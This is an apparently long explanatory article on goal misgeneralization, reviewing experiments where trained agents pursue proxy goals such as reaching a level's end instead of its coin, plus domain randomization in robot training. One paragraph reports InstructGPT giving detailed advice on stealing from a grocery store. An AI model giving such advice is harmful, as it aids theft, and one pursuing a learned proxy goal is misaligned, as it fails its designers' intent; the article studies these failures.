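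The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it left chests closed and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The team describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

Hoarding keys reduces an agent's return much less than getting stuck does. The team discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so reaching the last chest 100 steps late reduces its value by only about 10 percent, while an agent that never reaches it loses the whole reward. The average return was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels, but that difference is hard to interpret by itself because the two sets of levels may not contain the same number of chests that an agent can open. The agent's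 route is better evidence of its goal, because an agent that valued keys only as a means of opening chests would not delay a reward to collect keys it couldn't use.

An agent had to learn to look for keys to do well in training, whereas the far end of a CoinRun level was only where the coin happened to be. The flaw in the generator was that it kept keys scarce in every training level, so the agent never had enough of them and never had to stop collecting.

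### Fixed features other than position

Shah and colleagues collected further cases in which the feature that stayed the same had nothing to do with where an object was.

An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit five coloured spheres in an order it did not know, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. The generator varied the obstacles. In training, a second player was sometimes present and always visited the spheres in the right order, so following it worked well. The researchers then replaced this player with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though its input included its past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to detect the mistake.

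In a 14 by 14 grid, an agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it without a shield. Each shield destroyed one monster and was then used up. The best policy was to collect shields while any monsters remained and apples after that. Some agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, which usually ended before the monsters were dead, so monsters were almost always present during training. In 200-step episodes, these agents kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200.

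Monsters were constantly present in that generator because of the episode length the designers chose, not because of a separate setting for monsters. The short-episode agents had some evidence for the intended goal, since they ate some apples in training and never earned any reward for picking up a shield. But this evidence was too weak to teach them when to stop collecting shields.

In one experiment, an agent earned a point for every tree it chopped down in a grid that held up to ten. New trees appeared more slowly when fewer were standing. Under the researchers' formula, the chance of a new tree appearing at each step was about 29 percent with nine trees standing, 17 percent with three, and one in a million with none. The agent learned continuously, without separate episodes. At first it was so bad at chopping that getting faster always earned it more points. Once it was good enough, it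 usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never came back.

Here the fixed feature was the agent's own lack of skill, so inspecting the generator's settings would not have revealed it. The agent reached new states as it became more competent, even though the environment had not changed.

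The last clear case involves no reinforcement learning. Researchers prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer asks the user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it first generated a needless question, such as what the value of 6 was. The prompt began with instructions to give the answer once all the values were known, but in every example the computer had asked a question before answering, and Gopher followed that pattern.

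Shah and colleagues describe InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human preferences, as only a possible case. The model gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They suspect that it was trained mostly on harmless questions, so the fixed feature would be that the question was harmless. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded answers like this one. In that case, the reward would be at fault.

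### Separating a wrong goal from incompetence

All of these cases require a judgement that the agent was pursuing a goal and not merely failing. Sometimes the difference is obvious. Langosco and colleagues caused a capability failure in CoinRun by altering the contrast of the images the agent received, and the result looks unlike an agent that clears every obstacle but leaves the coin behind. Their formal test uses the "agents and devices" method, which Orseau, McGill and Legg published in 2018.

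The method compares two explanations of a path $\tau$, the sequence of squares and moves that an observer records. According to the first, an agent was trying to reach some square, with occasional random steps. The observer does not know which square or how often the steps were random, so the method averages over both:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\int_0^1 p(\tau\mid g,\rho)\,d\rho$$

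Here $G$ is the set of possible goals, which includes every accessible square and the intended goal, and $\rho$ is the probability of a random step. The second explanation is a device, which follows a fixed table of responses to what is directly in front of it: an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal. Averaging over all such tables gives $p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from an agent is

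$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)+p_{\text{device}}(\tau)}$$

If a mouse crosses an open floor, turns once and stops on a particular square, one choice of $g$ makes this path very likely. A device has trouble producing the path because every stretch of open floor gives it the same input, with no cue for when to turn. If the mouse moves erratically instead, no single target explains its steps, and the device explanation fits better.

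The test clearly separated the two kinds of failure in a 20-by-20 grid maze, but the paths came from scripts that Koch and colleagues wrote, not from trained networks. The script for goal misgeneralization took the shortest route from a random start to the old goal after the real one had moved. The script for capability failure moved at random for 50 steps, unless it happened to cross the one route it could navigate, which it then followed to the end. Two more scripts imitated an agent in its training environment and an agent that finds the goal wherever it is.

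The experiment therefore shows that the criterion gives sensible results when the right answer is known and the behaviours are very different. It does not classify the agents that ran past the coin, and its scripted paths are much tidier than a real agent's. A network that chooses between the cheese and the corner according to distance, or ends up at neither, would be a harder test. The evidence for a wrong goal in the three games is the agents' behaviour in them, and the counts of missed coins are the strongest part of that evidence.

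A mouse that walks straight to the cheese counts as an agent too, which is why the team's definition also requires a low reward.

### Whether the researchers built the failure themselves

The researchers changed every one of these games, and in two of them the changes arguably created the failure they reported. In Maze, the standard generator already varied the position of the cheese, and the team had to switch this off to produce a mouse that went to the corner. In Keys and Chests, they replaced Heist's gem and coloured locks and chose both the training ratio and the test ratio. These two experiments show that a fixed feature can produce a wrong goal, but they give little evidence of how often generators contain such features by accident.

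In CoinRun, by contrast, the team kept the original training levels and moved the coin only for the test. Cobbe and colleagues had placed the coin at the far right of every level in 2018 for a study of memorization, and they kept it there in their Procgen version.

The team also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published for a different purpose. In the modified levels, it too went to the end and collected the coin only by accident, so the failure does not depend on how this team trained its agents.

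CoinRun's designers put its coin at the end of the level, but a platform game does not need this arrangement. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* describes a companion game by the same designers, CoinRun-Platforms, that scatters several coins at random across the level. Like CoinRun, the Procgen game Ninja puts its reward, a mushroom, at the end of the level, which makes "reach the mushroom" and "reach the end" just as hard to tell apart.

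Another objection is that the test was unfair. Cobbe and colleagues originally described the task as collecting the coin "that lies at the end of the level", which includes both the object and its location. Koch and colleagues concede that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pursue the coin when training never separated it from the end of the level. They reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem difficult, and that more realistic environments are likely to contain proxies that are just as reliable in training. Their reply is sound, but it implies that the fault lies in the levels rather than in the agent.

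It is unclear from this evidence how common such failures are. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, so those examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs. The agent that followed its partner is an exception, since other researchers had built it to study how agents learn from one another. To measure the rate, Shah and colleagues suggest estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training lead to a wrong goal when they vary at test time.

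## Which of the permitted goals an agent learns

When several goals earn full reward in training, Lemma 1 of Friedl and colleagues does not determine which one the agent will learn. That depends on the learning algorithm and the network, which make some goals easier to learn than others.

### Simple, dense and conspicuous features

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy can be easier because it is denser, meaning the agent makes progress towards it more often. They suggest this helps explain why the agent in Keys and Chests hoarded keys, since each key was an early sign that a reward was coming. They did not test this explanation separately.

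A proxy can also be easier because it relies on simpler features. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this precise for networks that learn from labelled examples. They treat learning as a search for the rule $H$ that gives the shortest total description of the data $D$:

$$L(H)+L(D\mid H)$$

Here $L(H)$ is the length of the rule, and $L(D\mid H)$ is the length of the information needed to recover the data once the rule is known. The theory predicts that a network keeps a simple shortcut until it has enough data that a more complex rule would reduce $L(D\mid H)$ by more than it increases $L(H)$. In tests on partly synthetic data, networks moved from feature to feature in the predicted order.

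The theory is about classification, but it suggests why rare distinguishing levels might not be enough. Suppose "go to the cheese" takes 200 more bits to describe than "go to the corner", and each maze with the cheese elsewhere adds 2 bits to the corner rule's total. The cheese rule has the lower total after 100 such mazes. If one level in a thousand is such a maze, reaching 100 of them takes about 100,000 levels.

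How easily a network can detect a feature matters too. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), networks learned to classify handwritten digits from images in which an extra pixel could also predict the label. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, a standard algorithm, did better than those trained with the newer Muon when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright. The proposed explanation is that gradient descent concentrates on the more prominent feature, whereas Muon learns both at more similar rates.

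What counts as simple also depends on the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used images that combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, either of which could predict the label. A standard network relied mostly on the digit. Changing only the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, could shift the network towards either part of the image.

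### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn to seek an object by its colour or its shape. They replaced the cheese in the maze with a yellow diagonal line, placed at random so that the agent could not rely on its position. Both "go to the yellow object" and "go to the line" earned full reward in training. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

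Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found other possible explanations for this apparent preference for colour over shape. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time and the gem only about 20 percent of the time. The agent often could not see the red line, so it could not have chosen it.

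A rough calculation suggests that visibility was not the whole cause. Suppose the two objects disappear independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever it can see, choosing at random if it sees both or neither. That agent would pick the gem about 65 percent of the time, well below 89 percent.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the visibility problem by building a simpler game with 5 by 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects redrawn in pure colours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels, and tested each agent on 1,000 levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference and got through the maze just as well.

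When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now chose the line, while others still chose the gem. The researchers trace this to the way computers store colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a combination of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the green channel. To such an agent, a red line is hard to detect and a yellow gem is bright, so it goes to the gem. When the line is green, the agent goes to the line instead, because it is as bright as the gem and also has the familiar shape.

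To check this, the researchers trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56 percent of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. Much of the apparent preference for yellow therefore came from which colour channel an agent happened to favour. A designer listing the goals that fit this generator would probably include "yellow things" and "lines" but not "things that are bright in the green channel".

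The channel explanation does not account for one result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on a red line against black, which is visible in only one channel, and expected no misgeneralization. But when offered a yellow line or a red gem, about half of these agents went for the gem, and the researchers could not explain why. In related tests, similar agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, possibly because the lines looked like walls to them. One guess is that the same avoidance is involved here, since yellow contains green.

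Langosco and colleagues reported that their results were consistent across several seeds, but a few seeds can miss unusual agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one training run in 512 produces such an agent, someone who trains ten agents has about a 98 percent chance of not getting one.

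### When shape outweighs colour

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour to the goal an agent learned. Their agents learned to reach an object in randomly generated 8 by 8 mazes. The object was black, red or blue, and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Its colour and shape stayed the same throughout a stage of training, so an agent rewarded for reaching a red cross could have learned to seek red things, crosses or only red crosses.

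The researchers trained 12 agents, one on each possible object. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which brought the total to 108 agents. For the tests, they added green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For each pair, every agent had to choose between the two objects in 100 mazes.

Nothing in this training required an agent to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. To find out whether it did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers object A to object B with probability

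$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}(A)-\text{score}(B))}}$$

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it preferred in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct 89.73 percent of the time, averaged across nearly 300 agents, including others that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. This shows that each agent's choices were largely consistent with one another. It does not measure how well those choices can be predicted from the agent's training, which they tested separately.

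Agents usually favoured objects with the same shape as their training goal over objects with the same colour. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But there were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly attracted to diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black.

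Several differences might explain why the two sets of maze experiments disagree. In the original yellow-line test, a visible object covered only one to four coloured pixels, whereas each square in Brown and Young's mazes was 16 by 16 pixels. Object size cannot be the only reason, because squares in the simplified game of Ramanauskas and Şimşek were about 13 pixels wide and most of their agents still chose the gem. The networks also differed, as did the colours, since yellow uses two colour channels while Brown and Young's red and blue use one each.

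The choice of shapes may matter just as much. If Brown and Young had tested only the red diamond, they would have concluded that colour beats shape. The yellow-line experiments compared one line with one gem, which is too narrow a test to show whether agents generally prefer shape or colour. But Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than any single agent's preferences, which might change with another seed.

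Research outside these mazes has not established a general ranking either. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), image classifiers could use any of several equally predictive cues in pictures of simple shapes, and every type of network tested favoured colour by a wide margin. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), agents that learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to apply a new, ambiguous word to objects of the same colour.

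Brown and Young cite earlier work in which image networks favoured shape over colour. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) cautions that such results may have come from comparing shape only with colour, since later research suggests that networks rely on local texture. Training can also change which features a network uses. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018), a network that learned to name objects by shape developed first-layer filters that looked the same in all three colour channels, because naming objects by shape did not require it to distinguish colours.

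### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young's two-stage agents show that the latest generator does not alone determine which goal an agent learns. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, learned to value crosses but remained strongly attracted to blue objects and diamonds. The same pattern held across the two-stage agents. The second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so the agent never lost reward for being attracted to them.

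When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second strengthened the agent's preference for that feature but taught it less about the new one. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross. Its attraction to red already brought it to the new goal, so it had little need to learn the shape. Reversing the order could therefore change an agent's preferences considerably, though Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

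### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ that records its colour and shape.
2. Give the object a value $v=\phi\cdot Sw$. The list $w$ holds the ten numbers that training changes. The matrix $S$ sets how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how far training on one feature affects the value of another.
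3. Turn values into choices. With two objects in the maze, the probability of reaching an object is proportional to $e^v$, and the probability of reaching neither is proportional to 1.
4. Simulate a stage of training by adjusting $w$ in small steps so that the simulated agent reaches its goal more often. An extra term, weighted by a number $\tau$, keeps it from becoming completely certain.
5. For a second stage, repeat the simulation with the new goal, starting from the $w$ left by the first.
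6. Compare the predicted choices with those of real agents, and adjust $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to reduce the error.

The method uses the same 57 fitted numbers for every agent. Once these are fixed, it can predict a new agent's choices from just a list of training goals.

If no other object is present, the simulated training continues until the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. Starting from $w=0$, the value of any other object $\phi'$ after training on $\phi$ is then

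$$v(\phi')=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'^{\top}SS^{\top}\phi}{\phi^{\top}SS^{\top}\phi}$$

The fraction measures how similar the two objects are, according to the fitted matrix. Applied to Brown and Young's published values, the formula gives these results:

| Training goal | Value of an object with the same shape | Value of an object with the same colour |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 63% of the goal's value | Red plus: 29% |
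| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 42% of the goal's value | Red plus: 73% |

The method reproduces the exception for diamonds. In the fitted matrix, crosses, rings and pluses all have a stronger effect than any colour, but diamonds have a weaker effect than red and blue.

It also accounts for the effects of earlier training. Once an agent has trained on a red diamond, a red cross already has 42 percent of the value it needs. Training on the red cross then changes $w$ only 58 percent as much as it would in a new agent, so the agent learns less about crosses. If the agent first trained on a blue diamond, which has almost nothing in common with a red cross, training on the cross leaves the diamond with about 91 percent of its value. Brown and Young compare this to models of animal conditioning, in which an animal that already expects food after one signal learns little about a second signal presented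 alongside the first.

This table compares the full method with simpler versions. The error is the mismatch between predicted and observed choices on training sequences left out of the fit. Assigning every outcome equal probability gives an error of 0.368. The accuracy figures come from a fit to all the agents.

| Version | Error on new training sequences | Accuracy, counting "neither" as an outcome | Accuracy between the two objects alone |
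|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 87.71% | 79.03% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 87.10% | 78.58% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 77.28% | 71.69% |

An agent's earlier goals clearly help to predict its choices, but knowing their order adds little on average. Brown and Young also fitted the method only to single-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage ones. Its error was 0.185, well below the 0.378 from guessing.

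These predictions require many similar agents to fit the method to. Brown and Young used 298, all with the same type of network, learning algorithm and kind of maze. Someone must also list the relevant features in advance, and the method cannot detect a proxy, such as brightness in one colour channel, that is not on the list. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices had an error of 0.125 under that assumption and 0.092 without it, so some agents probably responded to particular combinations of colour and shape.

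### Agents with several attractions

The CoinRun agents are another reason for caution in describing an agent by a single goal. Their training algorithm uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward as a baseline for evaluating those actions. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's predictions for 950 images from different parts of a level and found that they were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. On average, a visible coin made no discernible difference to the predictions.

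The researchers then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic gave its highest value just before the wall, so an agent acting on those predictions would have stayed there. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, which always went together in training because no agent could get past the wall. The critic does not choose actions after training, so the agent's behaviour reveals only the actor's proxy. Still, the mismatch shows that an actor can learn a bad proxy of its own, and Langosco and colleagues note that this could happen even if the critic had learned the correct values.

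In the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied, the cheese and the corner both directly affected the agent's actions. Going to the corner would not have earned full reward even in training, because the cheese was often near the corner rather than in it. The two goals were therefore not perfectly tied, and the network did not learn just one of them.

Mini and colleagues could influence the two attractions separately. They recorded how the network's internal values changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that difference while the mouse was moving. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference, recorded when they moved the top right end of the maze higher, made it more likely to head for the corner. Both adjustments worked when applied together. But adding the cheese difference did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and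 subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

Changing one number out of 32,768, in a channel that tracked the cheese, could also redirect the mouse. The mouse often went to the place the altered number indicated, though it was harder to send to places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also tracked it.

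It is debatable whether these changes affected what the mouse pursued or only what it perceived. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and altering a cheese-tracking channel may only have given the network a false location for the cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests that the failure may come from specific channels that become unreliable in mazes unlike those used for training. If those channels track the cheese, some trips to the corner are partly failures of perception, although the mouse still walks there competently.

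Both the cheese and the corner seem to attract this mouse, to a degree that depends on the maze. Neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" fits its behavior in every maze, so it is hard to name the one unintended goal that Shah and colleagues' definition requires. A test with the cheese in only one new place could therefore make the same network look as if it had learned the intended goal or ignored it completely, depending on the location.

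## What physical randomization teaches robots trained in simulation

A robot simulator generates levels much as a maze program does, but it varies physical properties such as mass, friction, lighting and the height of a table. Roboticists choose which properties to vary so that a policy will work on a real machine, and they rarely consider how the choice affects goals. It still has a large effect on behaviour. For example, the terrain in the simulator can determine whether a walking robot learns to climb stairs or falls on them. But sim-to-real experiments mostly measure whether a robot succeeds and how it moves, and they offer no clear counterpart to the CoinRun agent that competently ran past the coin.

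### From a list of parameters to a policy

Siekmann, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Bipedal Stair Traversal via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for Cassie, a human-scale robot with two legs, to walk without cameras. Their treatment of the robot's physics follows the usual steps:

1. Choose the parameters. They varied joint damping, mass, ground friction, errors in the joint sensors and the rate at which the controller runs.
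2. Choose a range for each. Mass went from 0.5 to 1.7 times its standard value and the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.1. The controller ran at 37 to 42 steps per second, so 24 to 27 milliseconds passed between actions.
3. Sample. The simulator drew most values at the start of an episode and kept them until the end. It redrew the controller rate at every step, to imitate the irregular delays of real hardware.
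4. Train the policy to maximize its average return over these draws.
5. Transfer the policy to the robot without further training.

If the parameters are $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ and each has a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$, training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi_i\sim U(l_i,u_i)}\left[V^R(\pi;\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)\right]$$

where $U$ means that every value in the range is equally likely. Because the simulator draws each parameter separately, no parameter on the list can predict another. Anything missing from the list keeps its default value in every level.

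Delay is easy to overlook when choosing what to randomize. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) points out that many simulators advance the physics only after the policy returns an action. Every level therefore has zero delay unless someone adds it. A real robot keeps moving while the policy computes, so each command responds to an outdated measurement.

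The list of randomized parameters has grown. Tobin and colleagues varied mainly appearance in 2017, and Xue Bin Peng and colleagues randomized a robot's dynamics in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI automated the choice of ranges for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. Its method, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single value for every parameter. In some episodes, it sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, then widens the range if the policy performs well enough there and narrows it if the policy performs badly. Isaac Lab, a current robot simulator, supports the same approach and can update the ranges whenever it resets an environment.

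Automatic widening sets the ranges, but the designer still has to choose which parameters to vary. The widening could also stall. Suppose a gripper has learned to reach for where an object usually lies, without checking where it is. As the range of positions widens, the gripper starts to miss objects near the edge, so the range stops growing just when training begins to penalize the habit. Training on those edge episodes may correct the habit, and the range can then grow again. This is a deduction from the widening rule, not an experimental result.

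### Reading a kitchen generator as a specification

In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It learned household tasks, such as putting a mug in a sink, entirely in simulation and by imitation instead of from rewards. Most of its training came from about 200,000 movement sequences that a motion planner had computed in 100 generated houses. Training therefore reduced average error instead of raising average return, but the generator's ranges still determined which kitchens counted toward that average.

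Baik and Lee publish the ranges they used, so we can infer what the policy had an incentive to ignore and what it could rely on. The last column of this table lists those inferences.

| Feature | Range in training | What the policy could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour | Any colour | Colour does not affect how to handle an object |
| Light intensity | About 0.35 to 2.8 times the standard level | Brightness does not matter |
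| Robot's starting position | Anywhere free in the room, facing any direction | No single route works, so it has to look for the object |
| Cabinet height | Average 0.85 m, standard deviation 3 cm | Cabinets are about 0.85 m high |
| Object mass | 0.1 to 0.5 kg | Objects are light |
| Object orientation | Turned about the vertical axis in steps of 30 degrees | Objects stand upright |
| Robot colour | Nearly black | Its own arms are dark |

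Object colour varies across the whole range and none of the 35 tasks depends on it, so nothing in the policy's movement training required it to treat a red mug differently from a blue one. The policy may still be able to recognize colours, because Baik and Lee built it on a network already trained on images and text.

Cabinet height is close to the opposite case. About 95 percent of draws fall between 0.79 and 0.91 m, and only about one in 2,300 should exceed 0.95 m. If height was drawn once for each of the 100 houses, the tallest cabinet was probably about 0.93 m. The policy could do fairly well by assuming the average height, but an error of a few centimetres can spoil a grasp, so checking the actual height would also have helped somewhat. The policy had almost no practice with a counter at 1 m.

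A table that lists each feature's range separately cannot show which features occur together. According to the task list, the robot puts mugs, bowls and bottles in the sink, but it puts apples only on the table, in a bowl, or beside a bowl or mug. A policy could follow the instruction or partly guess the destination from the object. Asking it to put an apple in the sink would help show which it does, but that was not one of the real-world tasks.

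The published ranges also describe only part of the training data. In a second stage, Baik and Lee added 22,000 sequences that the policy had produced in other simulated environments, where cabinets may have had other heights.

Baik and Lee scored the policy by the share of subgoals it completed in a real mock kitchen, averaged over five tasks. It scored 54.4 percent in the standard kitchen and 53.6 percent after they changed the backgrounds and lighting. A policy fine-tuned on 200 real demonstrations per task fell from 67.8 to 47.2 percent. These results support the inference that the simulation-trained policy had learned to ignore backgrounds and lighting. Baik and Lee acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of any single randomized factor, so the claims about cabinet height, mass and the colour of the arms remain untested.

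### Table height against textures

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) isolated individual randomization factors in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*. They trained a vision-language-action model on five tabletop tasks: pressing a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. For each task and each choice of randomized factors, the model learned from 100 simulated demonstrations. The team then ran it on a real robot, varying the table covering, the lighting, the objects, the positions of the task objects and the number of distractors (irrelevant objects on the table).

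This table gives the real-world success rate for each choice of factors, averaged over the five tasks.

| What varied in simulation | How much it varied | Average real success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7.2% |
| Distractors | Drawn from 731 objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | Colour, type, intensity and position | 12.9% |
| Background | 11,000 textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | Up to 1 cm | 20.8% |
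| Table height | Up to 3 cm up or down | 26.6% |
| All five | As above | 37.8% |

Moving the simulated table by at most 3 cm helped more than using 11,000 textures did, even though the real tests changed the table's covering and, as far as the protocol describes, not its height. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation strengthens the connection between what the policy sees and how it moves. That makes sense, because a new texture leaves the correct movement unchanged, while a higher table requires the arm to stop sooner. If the table's height never changes, the policy can learn to reach to one fixed depth. Small errors in the position of the real camera or table may also have made spatial tolerance especially useful in this laboratory. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

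The ranking is based on averages, and it varied by task. For the two bottles, moving the camera helped slightly more than moving the table. Appearance also mattered more when combined with other variations. Adding backgrounds to table height and camera position gave an average of 34.2 percent. Given this result, the narrow range of cabinet heights in *SimVLA* seems less restrictive, since a few centimetres of variation may be enough to teach a policy to judge height from the image. The result does not show that the policy would cope with heights far outside that range.

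How often the simulator redraws a value also affects real-world success. When Jin and colleagues changed the camera position at every simulation step instead of once per episode, the real-world success rate rose by 2.7 to 8.4 percentage points, depending on the task. Doing the same with backgrounds added 1.9 to 12.9 points. They kept the table height and the distractors constant within each episode, because changing them partway through could disrupt the task.

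Accurate physics mattered less than realistic rendering. In one test, the team cut simulated gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s², made surfaces almost frictionless and made objects bouncier. Policies trained under these conditions succeeded in about 30 percent of real trials, compared with 37.8 percent for policies trained with normal physics. Crude rendering lowered the average to about 15 percent. These policies imitate demonstrated movements and output target joint angles, which probably makes them less sensitive to gravity than policies for a robot that has to balance.

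Reinforcement learning also made the model more robust, even without randomization. A version trained only on demonstrations from an unvaried simulator succeeded in 5.6 percent of real trials. Reinforcement learning in the same simulator raised this to 33.4 percent, and adding randomization raised it to 42.8 percent. Reinforcement learning probably helped in part because an arm learning by trial and error reaches many positions that the demonstrations never include.

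All of these figures are success rates, so they are evidence about capability. A policy that misses the bell because the table is 2 cm too high has not adopted another goal. Distractors reduced success more than any other change to the real scene, which could in principle mean that the arm competently reached for the wrong object. Testing this would require recording what the arm touched, because touching the wrong object and missing the right one both count as failures.

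### Stairs without a new reward

Earlier training for Cassie used flat ground or slight slopes. Siekmann and colleagues added staircases with 1 to 8 steps, each 10 to 21 cm high and 24 to 30 cm deep. They varied each step by up to 1 cm so that the policy could not rely on the first few steps to predict the exact dimensions of the rest. Episodes began on the stairs or up to 10 m in front of them.

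The reward stayed the same. It covered matching a commanded speed, keeping the body oriented, lifting and placing the feet in rhythm, and moving smoothly and efficiently, but had no term for stairs. The team's first successful version had used a more complicated reward and additional inputs. When they removed these, they discovered that adding stairs to the simulator was enough.

In simulation, policies trained without stairs almost never managed to climb a flight of five steps. On a real outdoor staircase, a policy trained on stairs succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts to go up and all 10 attempts to go down. Training on stairs therefore added a new capability but left the robot's goal the same, which was to follow the commanded speed. The policies trained without stairs fell because they lacked that capability.

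Training on stairs also changed how the robot walked where there were no stairs. Stair-trained policies lifted the foot higher and brought it down more steeply, which makes the toe less likely to catch on the front of a step. They also used about 21 percent more energy on flat ground at 1 m/s. Their cost of transport, the energy used per unit of distance and weight, averaged 0.46, compared with 0.38 for policies trained on flat ground.

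A simple calculation shows why a robot that cannot see would learn this gait. Suppose a low step costs 0.01 in energy, a high step costs 0.05, and tripping on a stair costs 1. If a stair lies ahead with probability $p$, the expected costs are

$$\text{low step: } 0.01+p \qquad\qquad \text{high step: } 0.05$$

When stairs are common enough in training that $p$ exceeds 0.04, a blind robot's best policy is to lift its feet high everywhere, even in a long, empty corridor. The level distribution again acts as a prior. The numbers are invented, but they imply that a robot warned of stairs could save energy by walking normally the rest of the time.

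To test this, Siekmann and colleagues trained another group of policies with one extra input, a signal that was on when stairs were within a metre. On flat ground with the signal off, these policies had a cost of transport of 0.39, almost as low as that of policies never trained on stairs. With the signal on, it rose to 0.47, although the ground was still flat. Most of the extra effort was therefore a precaution against stairs the robot could not detect, which changed how it moved but not its goal.

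Training on varied terrain did not teach every skill the terrain required. Policies without memory did poorly on stairs even after training on them, and the robot tended to trip when climbing stairs with gaps between the steps, even when training included them. Sometimes the reward also has to change. *Learning Vision-Based Bipedal Locomotion for Challenging Terrain* (2023) describes a two-legged robot that developed fast leg swings while training on difficult ground. Its designers added a reward term for gentler foot movements. Policies trained without the term could work in simulation, but they stumbled and hit obstacles much more often, which prevented transfer to the real robot.

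### The cost of wide ranges

The stair-ready gait illustrates a more general trade-off. Lee explains that training over a wide range can favour cautious actions that work acceptably under many conditions but are best under none. For example, a robot that must handle both slippery and rough floors may move slowly on both. Lee gives no measurements, but the argument follows from maximizing an average when the policy cannot identify the current conditions.

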